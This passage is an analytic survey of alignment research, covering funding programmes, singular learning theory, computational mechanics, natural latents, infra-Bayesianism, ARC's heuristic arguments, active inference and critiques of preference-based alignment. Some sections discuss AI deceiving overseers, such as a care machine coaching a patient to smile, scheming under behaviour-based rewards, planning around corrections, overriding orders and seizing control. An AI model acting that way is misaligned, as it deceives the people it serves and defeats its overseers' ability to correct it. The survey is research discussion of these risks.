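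Bergemann and colleagues call their paper preliminary and its setting oversimplified. Like Thornley, they applied standard tools from their field to a problem that AI researchers had already identified. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) cited their paper within about a month, but the test of the work will be whether anyone who trains or deploys models uses it.

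### A result from ordinary machine learning

The programme also partly funded a study that did not draw on an unusual discipline. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested the method that Li, Wichers and colleagues had used to steer what models learn from alignment training. The method involves first training the models on documents about how they should behave.

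Baines and colleagues invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When the fair choice and the most profitable one later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

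The documents also did little to make models follow rules that the later examples left out. One model followed such rules 53% of the time after reading the documents, compared with 19% without them. For another model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Baines and colleagues conclude that public evidence doesn't show that the method can address the core difficulties of aligning powerful AI, though they note that AI companies may use better versions.

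This is useful evidence for premise 2 because it shows a promising current method failing under a small disturbance. But producing it took standard machine-learning skills. The Alignment Project's early output is therefore more consistent with the modest belief that a portfolio should include some outsiders than with the belief that outsiders are more likely to succeed.

### What happened to the programme

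In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised a second round of grants for summer 2026. UK AISI later said on the programme's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. By then Irving and several colleagues who had run the Alignment Project were leaving to start Resolution.

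Their new organisation, Resolution, recruits differently. Irving told Tom Reed in a podcast recorded in June 2026 that theory is badly underexplored because AI companies have done so well by tinkering. He plans to hire mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, and have them use AI systems to speed up much of the work. But Resolution wants experienced researchers, not people who still need a lot of mentoring, and its founders worry that this could harm younger researchers with ideas of their own. They also think people from different fields need to work in the same building, because groups that share ideas every six months will have few chances to do so before superintelligence arrives.

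Resolution says that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. Its founders were raising money for something bigger, so they had an interest in saying this, but it is hard to think of a clear counterexample. Terms such as "deceptive alignment" have changed what companies test for more than how they train models.

### What record would count as success

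None of these programmes had a control group, and they selected very different people. MIRI and Refine mostly attracted readers of the same few websites. PIBBSS chose fellows whom a mentor could use, and UK AISI chose established academics with detailed plans, along with some insiders. If the Alignment Project produces more good papers per person than Refine, the reason could be funding, discipline or career stage, since professors write more papers than people starting out.

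Counting papers or careers would also set the standard too low. Almost any programme that pays capable people for months will produce some papers, and many of those people will stay in the field because of the contacts they have made. For premise 4, a programme succeeds when a recruit develops a concept that researchers outside the programme use to solve or test something they couldn't before. "Deceptive alignment" probably qualifies. Logical induction is mathematically deeper, but few people have used it to make a model safer.

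The Alignment Project could provide a fairer comparison than the other programmes, since its outsiders and machine-learning researchers went through the same selection. After five years, UK AISI could ask experts who don't know the researchers' backgrounds to judge what each group had produced. It could also follow the 41 shortlisted applicants who got no grant, especially those who narrowly missed one, to see what the funding achieved regardless of discipline.

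Even this comparison would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose 30 of the projects came from outsiders, each with a 10% chance of producing a successful concept, and 30 from insiders, each with a 5% chance. Outsiders would be twice as likely to succeed, but in nearly a third of such trials they would produce no more successes than the insiders. Several rounds of grants would give a clearer answer. Irving told Reed that superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, though he hopes it will take 10 or 20. If the shorter estimate is right, funders will have to decide how many outsiders to recruit long before they know how the first 60 projects turned out.

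## Frameworks from mathematics and physics

Some ideas that outsiders have brought to alignment are old enough to judge by their results. Five frameworks from mathematics and physics restate alignment problems in terms that allow proofs or measurements, and researchers are still developing all five. Resolution remarks that no nonprofit working on theory has yet affected deep learning at the largest scale, and this applies to all five frameworks. However, at least one has attracted machine-learning researchers from outside the group that promotes it.

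### Singular learning theory

Both reporters in the vault problem get every training scene right, so the data doesn't determine which one is learned. Singular learning theory predicts which of several equally accurate solutions training will favour. Sumio Watanabe, a mathematical statistician, developed it for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour, as in neural networks. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who gave up a tenured post, worked with a research group called Timaeus to apply it to alignment.

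The theory's main quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the data constrain a solution. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and its loss exceeds the minimum by u² + v². The settings with excess loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so making ε a hundred times smaller makes the area a hundred times smaller. If instead only the sum of the parameters affects the output, and the excess loss is (u + v)², these settings form a strip along the line u = −v. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so the same change in ε makes its area only ten times smaller. The area shrinks like ε^λ, with λ = 1 for the disc and λ = ½ for the strip. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the strip example. A model with d parameters has λ = d/2 if the data constrain all of them, and a lower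 λ if some directions are free.

Watanabe showed that when a Bayesian learner has seen n examples, each region of parameter settings has a free energy of roughly

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss at the best point in the region. The probability that the learner ends up in a region is proportional to e^(−F), so low free energy wins. Take a simple solution with a loss of 0.30 and λ = 20, and a complicated one with a loss of 0.29 and λ = 60. After 10,000 examples their free energies are about 3,184 and 3,453, so the learner prefers the simple solution. After 100,000 they are about 30,230 and 29,691, and it prefers the complicated one. The switch comes at about 43,000 examples. Researchers at Timaeus think that real training also goes through a series of such transitions.

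If two solutions to the vault problem have equal loss, the odds in favour of the one with the lower coefficient are roughly n raised to the difference between the coefficients. If the honest reporter had λ = 20 and the human simulator λ = 22, a thousand examples would favour the honest reporter by about a million to one. If the coefficients were swapped, the odds would favour the simulator just as strongly. The theory therefore reduces ARC's question to which reporter has the lower coefficient, but doesn't answer it. Calculating coefficients exactly is hard even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) provides only upper bounds in some of the cases that earlier formulas don't cover.

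For larger networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by adding random noise to the trained weights, pulling them back towards their original values, and averaging how much the loss rises. In early 2024 Timaeus said its main doubts were whether anybody could estimate these quantities at sufficient scale and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models. A year later Timaeus reported that it had verified key predictions and scaled its methods to models with billions of parameters.

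*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the group's more recent experiments, on a very small language model called Pythia-14M. The researchers took 780,000 examples of a token in its context and estimated how each of the model's attention heads would respond if that example became slightly more common in the training data. Examples that produced similar responses formed 510 interpretable clusters, such as opening brackets in multiple-choice answers, or words like "thus" and "therefore". Half of the clusters matched features that another interpretability method had found, and the clusters stayed coherent in models up to 100 times as large. So the method finds real structure, though researchers could already find much of it in other ways.

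*Patterning* (2026) is closer to alignment because its aim is to control what a model learns. By giving some training examples more weight, it sped up or delayed the appearance of a known circuit, a group of components that continues repeated sequences. For a bracket-matching task that several algorithms solve perfectly in training, it also chose data to influence which algorithm the network learned. A developer who could do this with honest and dishonest reporters would have solved much of ELK, but would first need to know which data favour the honest one.

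*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* gives Bayesian learning as an example of a useful simplification that practical training only approximates. A newer objection is about the measurements. Ji and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, identified a circuit for matching brackets in Pythia-1B by removing components and seeing what broke. They then checked whether the geometry of the loss agreed with this result at all 154 released stages of training. They found that the usual way of adding noise moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions, so it measures something well outside the neighbourhood that the theory describes. When they pulled the weights back hard enough to preserve the predictions, the standard estimate reflected little except that pull.

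With a more careful method, they found that when the data began to constrain a component more tightly, the component usually became more important for the task, with a median correlation of 0.51. But most of this was a trend shared by the whole model, and it already showed up in the Fisher information, a standard measure of how steeply the loss curves. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the learning coefficient, distinguished components from one another but didn't track the growth of a component that had already joined the circuit.

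Defenders can reply that a measurement doesn't have to be strictly local to be useful, since the clusters in Pythia-14M matched features found independently. They can add that the geometry can be measured automatically for every component at every stage of training, while people have to work out circuits one task at a time. These seem like reasonable grounds for continuing the research, but so far the theory has added less to what ordinary curvature measurements show than its mathematics would suggest.

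This framework does quite well if judged by whether anyone outside the programme uses it. The Los Angeles group took it seriously enough to test it, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the people working on it as seeking the same goal as other theorists of deep learning with a different toolkit. This outside interest came after the theory's advocates had learned to train and inspect language models, although Watanabe's book had been available since 2009.

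### Computational mechanics

An honest reporter has to translate a predictor's beliefs, so it would help to know how a network represents them. Computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, describes the beliefs that an ideal predictor must have.

Imagine a source that repeats a cycle of three steps: it emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. A predictor that knows the cycle still has to work out which step comes next. It begins by giving each step a probability of one third. If it sees a 0, this was either the fixed 0 or a random digit that happened to be 0, and the first is twice as likely. So it now gives a probability of two thirds to the fixed 1 coming next and one third to the fixed 0. In general, if η is the list of probabilities and the predictor sees token x, the new list is

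η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Two different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token. After 01, the next digit must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. After 10, they are also equally likely, but because the next digit could be either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The predictions differ for the token after that, which is certain to be 0 in the first case but has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. One might expect a network trained only to predict the next token to ignore such differences, at least when they don't affect that token.

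*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small transformers. In the first experiment, the source had three hidden states, so every possible belief is a point in a triangle. The theory predicts that the beliefs an ideal predictor reaches form a fractal. The transformer had 64 activations at each position in the text. The researchers looked for the flat projection of these activations that best matched the predicted beliefs, and found the fractal there. Shai and Paul Riechers later built Simplex on this work.

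A flexible enough fit can produce almost any shape, so the controls matter. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the projection to 20% of the data and used it to plot the other 80%. When they shuffled which input went with which belief, the pattern collapsed to a point. A second source had 36 distinct beliefs, many of which implied the same next token. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). For this source, the researchers found the pattern only when they combined the activations of all the layers.

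Few theories from outside machine learning have made such a specific prediction about the inside of a network and had it confirmed. The prediction came from physics, but testing it required people who could train a transformer and read its activations. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues adapted the theory to account for how attention processes a whole text in parallel, and predicted the modified pattern that a one-layer transformer produces.

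The researchers designed the source in all of these experiments, so they knew the right beliefs in advance. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary English, and a complete one would be extremely long. In 2026 Simplex's Shai and Riechers, with colleagues, reported that transformers trained on several independent sources tend to represent beliefs about each source separately. Ten sources with three states each have 59,049 joint states, but a network that tracks them separately needs only two numbers for each source, or 20 in all. If language also divides into fairly independent parts, researchers might find its belief states one part at a time, which would partly solve the problem of length.

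A harder problem, which probes for truth also face, is separating facts from human beliefs in a model's representations. People's beliefs are among the hidden states that produce the text they write, so a model that predicts the text well should represent those beliefs as well as the facts. Computational mechanics might make it possible to find both in the activations, but a reporter would still need a way to tell them apart.

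### Natural latents

The pointers problem is to determine when something in a machine's model corresponds to a concept in a person's model. Wentworth hopes to address it through the natural abstraction hypothesis, which states that the structure of the world leads many different minds to the same high-level concepts. The experiments on whether models converge give this hypothesis mixed support. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask more precisely when a person can be certain that one of their concepts has a counterpart in any model that predicts the world equally well.

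Divide what both parties observe into two pieces, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ, something inferred rather than observed, is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one piece from the other.
- **Redundancy:** each piece is enough to work out Λ without the other.

Temperature is an example. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature can be measured from either of two distant portions, and someone who knows it learns nothing more about the molecules in one portion by examining the other.

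The main theorem assumes that the person and the machine make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has latent variables satisfying mediation. If the person's variable is natural, it must be a function of the machine's variables, however strange those are. This is because the person's variable can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is part of the information they share, and the machine's variables must account for all of that information. Conversely, a match is guaranteed only if the person's variable can be worked out from either one alone. The machine could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, because X₁ trivially explains the connection, so the person's variable must be a function of X₁. The same reasoning applies to X₂. Both results still hold if the conditions are met only approximately.

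This partially answers Arbital's question about carbon. Several chemical tests on a sample will each identify the element, and once a chemist knows the element, knowing the result of one test barely helps them predict another. So "carbon" is close to natural over those tests, and a physicist's model that predicts them equally well must contain something that identifies carbon. Carbon-14 passes the same tests, so it counts as carbon. A person who wants diamonds still has to decide whether they care about chemical behaviour or the number of neutrons.

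Comfort is less straightforward. The woman whose father is in a care home thinks he smiles on 90% of calls when he is comfortable and 30% when he isn't. If his condition doesn't change, comfort satisfies mediation, but it badly fails redundancy because a single smile raises her estimate of the chance that he is comfortable only to 75%. She can do much better by dividing forty calls into two sets of twenty. If she uses either set alone and guesses that he is comfortable only when he smiles on at least 13 of the twenty calls, she will be wrong about once in a thousand times, so comfort is very nearly natural over these sets.

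But the theorem assumes that the pattern of observations stays fixed, and a machine pursuing a goal will change it. If the machine coaches him to smile, forty calls no longer reveal his comfort, and the match worked out earlier may pick out smiling instead. Even without coaching, the theorem shows only that some function connects the two models, not how to find it in a trained network. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that a natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one requires the two pieces of evidence to agree perfectly about something and to be otherwise unrelated, which is rare.

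A defender can reply that the conditions at least identify which concepts are worth relying on. Comfort also affects his sleep, his appetite and what he says to the nurses, and faking all of these would be harder for a machine than producing a smile. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so people must already have similar concepts before they hear the words.

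The paper cites machine-learning evidence that networks converge, but itself contributes theorems and worked examples. It is more precise than de Blanc's method for translating between ontologies because it proves when a translation must exist. Researchers could test it by training two networks on the same data, looking for variables in one that meet the two conditions, and checking whether they can be recovered from the other. This would take interpretability skills, and until someone does it on realistic networks, machine-learning researchers have little reason to use the framework.

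### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian learner does well if one of its hypotheses is true. An AI system can't have a true hypothesis that describes the world in full detail, because the world contains the system itself and other agents at least as complicated. Vanessa Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism, at first with a collaborator who writes as Diffractor, for learners in this position. It restates part of alignment as the learning theory problem of what we can guarantee about an agent whose picture of the world is necessarily incomplete.

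An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only some features of the world and leaves the rest open. In the simplest version, it is a credal set, a collection of probability distributions with no weights for how likely each one is. The agent values each action by its lower expectation, the lowest average reward under any distribution in the set, and picks the action with the highest value. Suppose one slot machine pays £1 half the time, while another pays £1 with an unknown probability between 40% and 80%. A Bayesian who considers every value in that range equally likely expects an average of 60p from the second machine and plays it. An infra-Bayesian who has no grounds for any such weighting values the second machine at 40p and plays the first, which pays 50p on average.

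The most recent result is in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), which studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options like these while an adversary decides everything that the true hypothesis leaves open. The agent's regret is the gap between its total reward and what it could have guaranteed itself by knowing the true hypothesis from the start. Kosoy had earlier shown that a method exists whose regret over T rounds grows only about as fast as √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. But her proof did not show that a computer could run the method in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which it can, and showed that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient method exists for them.

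Planning for the worst case could make an agent too timid to be useful, since almost any action might end in disaster. The reply is that the adversary can choose only outcomes that the true hypothesis allows. The agent can rule out more disasters as it learns more about that hypothesis, and it can use ordinary probabilities wherever it has grounds for them.

A bigger problem is that the theory is far from working AI systems. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they call the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent. It had lower worst-case regret than standard agents and did well when another party could predict its choices. But it handled only problems in which an agent's actions never change its situation, which leaves out nearly everything that a coding agent does. Machine-learning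 researchers also already have a similar alternative that they know how to scale, the worst-case methods used in robust reinforcement learning. Kosoy and Pathak call their own result a small step towards alignment.

### Heuristic arguments

ARC's programme of heuristic arguments aims to estimate from a network's weights how often the network would do something catastrophic, even if such behaviour is too rare to show up in testing. The programme grew out of ARC's work on ELK and began with *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022).

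A heuristic estimator uses an argument about a mathematical expression to estimate its value. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a model that causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe on a random input is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ tries. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately and multiply the results, using about three million tries.

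For a few years the work moved slowly and was mostly about definitions. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposed that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, but described barriers to building an accurate one that meets this standard. In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an estimator match the accuracy of random sampling in the same computing time. The explanation doesn't have to be understandable to people, but the estimator must work without the assumption that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones.

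Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for simple networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method summarizes the inputs, including their averages and how they vary together, then calculates how each layer changes that summary. More elaborate versions also track how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. For networks of fixed depth and width n, they proved that the method can reach a given small error about n times faster than sampling, ignoring constant factors. In experiments with a width of 256, it was sometimes over 100 times more efficient, and its advantage in estimating an event's probability grew as the event became rarer.

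The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had published the basic method in a 2022 paper. Its later paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports that the researchers found the details that make the method accurate only because they had set out to beat sampling. Having a score to improve helped the theoretical work, much as it helps machine learning. The team also had mixed backgrounds. Jacob Hilton had worked at OpenAI, and *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes another author, Mike Winer, as a physics postdoc, the background that Wentworth asked for.

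Random networks have learned nothing, so they can't be deceptive. For trained networks, the estimator needs an explanation of what they have learned. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, argues that nobody knows how to decide what needs explaining. A model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words appear together in its training data. But if an explanation can include facts like this without giving reasons for them, it might also include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" without saying why, and deception could go undetected.

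A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. The explanation now has to account for everything the network computes and may take only facts about the network's data as given, preferably simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, whereas a model's good behaviour is about as complicated as the model. This distinguishes more clearly between what must be explained and what may be assumed, but the researcher acknowledged that it also makes the goal far more ambitious.

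In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer writes that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. He says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC also expects to need to observe networks during training, because cryptographers believe that a finished program can hide how it works from any efficient inspection. Its theorists will therefore eventually need access to real training runs. The part of the programme most relevant to the vault example would detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, as the footage does after a theft. Winer writes that nobody has yet turned this into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside while it tries to explain why networks perform well at all.

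## Frameworks from biology, cognitive science and philosophy

Singular learning theory and related approaches mostly concern what a trained network contains or how often it will fail. Biologists, cognitive scientists and philosophers have more often proposed frameworks for what goals an AI system should have, which again raises the problem of value specification.

### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference in the 2000s as a theory of the brain. On this theory, perception, learning and action all serve to make an agent's model of the world fit what it senses. The agent does this by keeping a quantity called variational free energy low:

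F = E_q[log q(s) − log p(s, o)] = D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − log p(o).

Here, o is what the agent observes, s is the hidden state of the world, p is the agent's model and q is its current estimate of s. D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they match. So F is low when the agent's estimate is accurate and its observations don't surprise it. As *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) explains, the agent can lower F by revising its estimate or by acting to change what it observes next.

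Preferences are modelled as prior beliefs. An agent that "prefers" to be warm believes that it is probably warm, and it acts to make that true. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), which Friston co-wrote, describes agents that score a plan by adding its risk and its ambiguity. Risk is the distance between the states the plan would lead to and the states the agent prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the state. An agent that minimises both will tend to explore or ask questions before it acts.

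Da Costa and colleagues propose that an AI should infer a person's model of the world from her behaviour, then act so that the world fits that model. They define a person's well-being as the logarithm of the probability that her model assigns to what she experiences, and harm as the negative of that. They also sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, in which a robot's only preference is that people suffer little harm. Such a robot might learn to obey orders because disobedience causes harm, and to protect itself because it can't help anyone once it is broken. It might also override an order for a person's own good, so Da Costa and colleagues suggest limiting its powers until it understands people well.

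Nobody had built such a robot when they wrote. It would need to represent other agents whose models differ from its own, a capability that they say "remains to be developed". They do cite a working system, AXIOM, which uses active inference to master arcade games within 10,000 steps of play, far fewer than deep reinforcement learning usually needs. This result is evidence about learning speed, not alignment. Active inference is used mainly in neuroscience, psychiatry and robotics.

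The strongest objection is that active inference moves the question of values into the choice of priors. For example, the care-home machine from the pointers problem can either arrange better care for a woman's father or coach him to smile. With better care, he is comfortable 80% of the time and smiles on 78% of calls. With coaching, he is comfortable 50% of the time and smiles on every call. The machine's prior could give a probability of 99% either to his being comfortable or to his smiling.

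| What the prior is about | Risk of better care | Risk of coaching | The machine chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| His comfort | 0.43 | 1.61 | Better care |
| His smiles | 0.49 | 0.01 | Coaching |

Ambiguity doesn't change either ranking. The same formula can produce a robot that cares well for people or one that deceives them, depending on the prior someone chooses. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They call choosing the preferred distribution a complex ethical question when a robot has to weigh several people's well-being, and they leave it open.

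One reply is that preferences are often easier to state as expected observations than as rewards, as *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) suggests. Another is that the machine can learn the prior from the person. But a person's model contains expectations as well as wishes. A commuter may think there is a 90% chance that her train will be late. Her well-being, as defined above, is then log 0.9 (about −0.1) if the train is late and log 0.1 (about −2.3) if it is on time, so the definition implies that a punctual train harms her. An advocate can reply that her model also includes a strong expectation of reaching work on time, which should count for more. The machine then has to work out which of her expectations are really wishes, and the theory doesn't provide a way to do this.

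### Social instincts as a reward function

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, treats value specification as the problem of designing a reward function. He expects someone will eventually build "brain-like AGI", which would learn by the same kind of algorithm as the human brain. He thinks that algorithm is a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. If so, the brain's reward function is worth studying, because it sometimes produces people who care about each other.

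In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain, produces useless signals at first and learns everything during life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits and sends the rewards that train the Learning Subsystem. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a human's might reward high social status.

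This division creates a difficulty much like ontology identification. A mouse's genes can build a brainstem circuit that makes the mouse run from a dark, expanding blob overhead, which is often a bird. Genes can't build a circuit that responds directly to the idea "my friend is in pain", because the cortex learns that idea during life and the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it. Yet people do react to the idea, so evolution seems to have produced a way to connect it to the circuits that genes build.

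In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes tries to explain how the brain produces these instincts. He proposes that innate detectors for faces, voices and similar cues switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person". Separately, a small learned predictor connects patterns in the cortex to bodily feelings, and it learns only while someone is attending to their own feelings. The signal briefly turns attention away from those feelings. For a fraction of a second, the predictor responds to what the other person seems to feel, and the Steering Subsystem can use the predictor's output as a reward.

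The sign of the reward depends on whether the brain has marked the other person as a friend or an enemy. In a simple version, the predictor might give −0.8 for somebody in pain. Multiplying by +1 for a friend gives a reward of −0.8, which would motivate compassion. Multiplying by −0.5 for an enemy gives +0.4, a positive reward for the enemy's pain, which is spite. Another signal makes the reward larger when more seems to be at stake. Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes people want to be admired, because it responds strongly to eye contact, and someone making eye contact with them is usually thinking about them.

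This reward matters for alignment because it depends on what the agent is thinking. Most rewards in machine learning depend only on visible behaviour, and Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that these will eventually produce AI that schemes. In practice, such rewards penalise a lie only when somebody detects it. If a lie earns 1 point and detection subtracts 10, lying increases the expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. ARC's human simulator exploits the same gap between what is true and what people can check.

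Byrnes also predicts that today's chatbots will be a poor guide to brain-like systems. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he attributes much of their good behaviour to imitation of human text, which a brain-like system would not rely on. Such a system would also keep learning after release, so lessons from a carefully designed "childhood" might not last. Developers now train an agent and fix the reward if they don't like what it does. He expects this to stop working once an agent can foresee the fix and plan around it.

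The best objection to the programme also comes from imitation. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* asks whether a model could learn from data how people invent things, including their social instincts, so that nobody has to reverse-engineer the hypothalamus. Byrnes replies that imitation makes a system safe only by limiting its ability, because a system that imitates people can't work things out far beyond what people already know. Language models produced original mathematical proofs in 2026, which counts against the broad form of that claim. But Byrnes also replies that his argument about scheming applies to language models too if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. On that view, the new proofs are reassuring only if imitation explains them.

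The neuroscience is uncertain as well. Byrnes is confident about the two subsystems, but calls his specific social circuits speculative and oversimplified. Many evolutionary psychologists reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes cites cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and aggression, and argues that intelligent sociopaths show that general intelligence doesn't require the usual social instincts. Neither point establishes the circuit he proposes, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* he asks for experimental data, especially maps of the brain's wiring. Even if his account is correct, the circuit would need changing before anyone put it into an AI, because it produces spite.

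The two-subsystem picture has attracted some interest outside alignment. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a writer who proposed in 2016 that evolution built many separate training signals into the brain calls the picture a remarkable synthesis. Turning it into an alignment method has been harder. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes compares a year of attempts to wading through waist-deep mud.

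### No better behaved than people

Ali Minai, a computer scientist at the University of Cincinnati, draws a different lesson from biology. In the position paper *Bounded Alignment*, he argues that complete control of a generally intelligent agent is impossible even in principle, and that the best we can hope for is behaviour that is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects. This is roughly what we expect of decent people and trained animals.

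He argues that safety and usefulness conflict. Obedience, honesty and transparency make an agent safe. But even a robot waiter would have to handle situations nobody foresaw, so it would need autonomy, creativity and the ability to keep learning. These traits would also allow it to disobey and deceive.

This conclusion depends partly on how Minai defines general intelligence, which is an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf. Under that definition, a generally intelligent agent has its own interests from the start. But a waiter can choose how to deal with a spilled drink without wanting anything apart from serving the customers. Minai could reply that all the general intelligence we know of comes with drives such as curiosity and self-preservation. Animals do have these drives, but they evolved under pressure to survive, and an AI's designers might choose to leave such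 drives out.

The standard may also be too low for machines. Suppose a million agents each make 1,000 decisions a day and 99.9999% of the decisions are acceptable. That leaves 1,000 unacceptable decisions a day, and one of them could be an attempt to take control. We tolerate imperfect people partly because other people can usually stop them. Minai accepts that we might be no more able to restrain much more intelligent agents than chimpanzees are to restrain us. He thinks we must either live with that risk or hope such agents never arrive.

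He proposes teaching values in stages, from the start of training. He compares the current practice of training a model on vast amounts of data and correcting its behaviour afterwards to civilising an adult raised by wolves. Children learn to avoid tantrums before they can do much damage, and people house-train dogs early.

Byrnes also reasons from brains but expects nearly the opposite. He thinks an agent that keeps learning will settle into whatever suits its reward function and the real world, much as grown children drop habits their parents taught them. A little evidence supports him, since the model that Baines and colleagues taught a charter of fair rules mostly stopped following it after a small change to its later training. But that model learned the rules by reading documents about them, whereas Minai wants values to develop alongside abilities. A fair test would train two otherwise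 identical agents, teaching one values at every stage and giving the other the same lessons at the end.

### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against the idea that aligning an AI system means satisfying one person's preferences, or many people's combined preferences, as far as possible. They argue that people form preferences from more basic values and reasons, sometimes can't rank their options, and may want things that nobody should help them get. They would instead hold a system to standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people it affects.

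Suppose a machine looks after a man in a care home. A machine acting as his carer has duties to him regardless of who pays for it, whereas one that serves only his daughter's preferences has reason to consider him only as far as she wants it to.

Critics can object that alignment doesn't require a definition of the good. A developer wants a system that carries out a particular task as the user meant it, and governments and markets can settle what people use it for. A child learns enough common sense for this without any moral theory. But common sense about a task seems to include moral and social judgement, especially for an assistant that will help with almost anything. Rough common sense may still be good enough if the system isn't searching a huge number of plans for the one that scores best.

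A more technical objection is that a reward function can depend on everything an agent has done, so it can already represent duties and promises. But a network may fail to learn a concept that its reward function can express. An agent trained on a few examples of kept promises might learn to keep promises only when somebody is likely to notice. Rejecting the standard theory of preference has also led to at least one concrete design, Thornley's shutdown proposal, which depends on an agent that can't rank some of its options. Practice has already moved some way in this direction, since Anthropic's constitution for Claude is closer to a description of a role than to a list of preferences.

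*Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) gives an older example of a system that does more than maximise. The system lists possible actions, removes the illegal ones using rules hand-written by programmers, and picks the most profitable of the rest. Holtman notes that companies routinely use such designs, although machine-learning researchers find them unfashionable. One advantage is that people can inspect the rules. But a capable planner may find a legal action with terrible results, just as Soares's cauldron-filling robot found plans that its programmer's patches didn't cover.

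*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a newer, relational proposal, argues that people construct their preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems. Suppose a woman likes long articles. One assistant finds her good ones and satisfies her 80% of the time. Another gradually gets her used to short clips, which are easier to supply, and then satisfies her 95% of the time. A test of how well each assistant meets her preferences at the time of the test would favour the second.

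Teachers and friends change people's preferences too, so the proposal needs a way to tell good influence from bad. Its advocates can appeal to people's longer-term commitments, but *Constructive Alignment* itself points out that when preferences come in several layers, it is unclear which layer should have authority. Researchers could still make progress with an experiment. They could ask people which changes in their own tastes they would welcome or regret, randomly assign them to one of the two kinds of assistant for several months, and see which assistant produced changes they had said they would regret.

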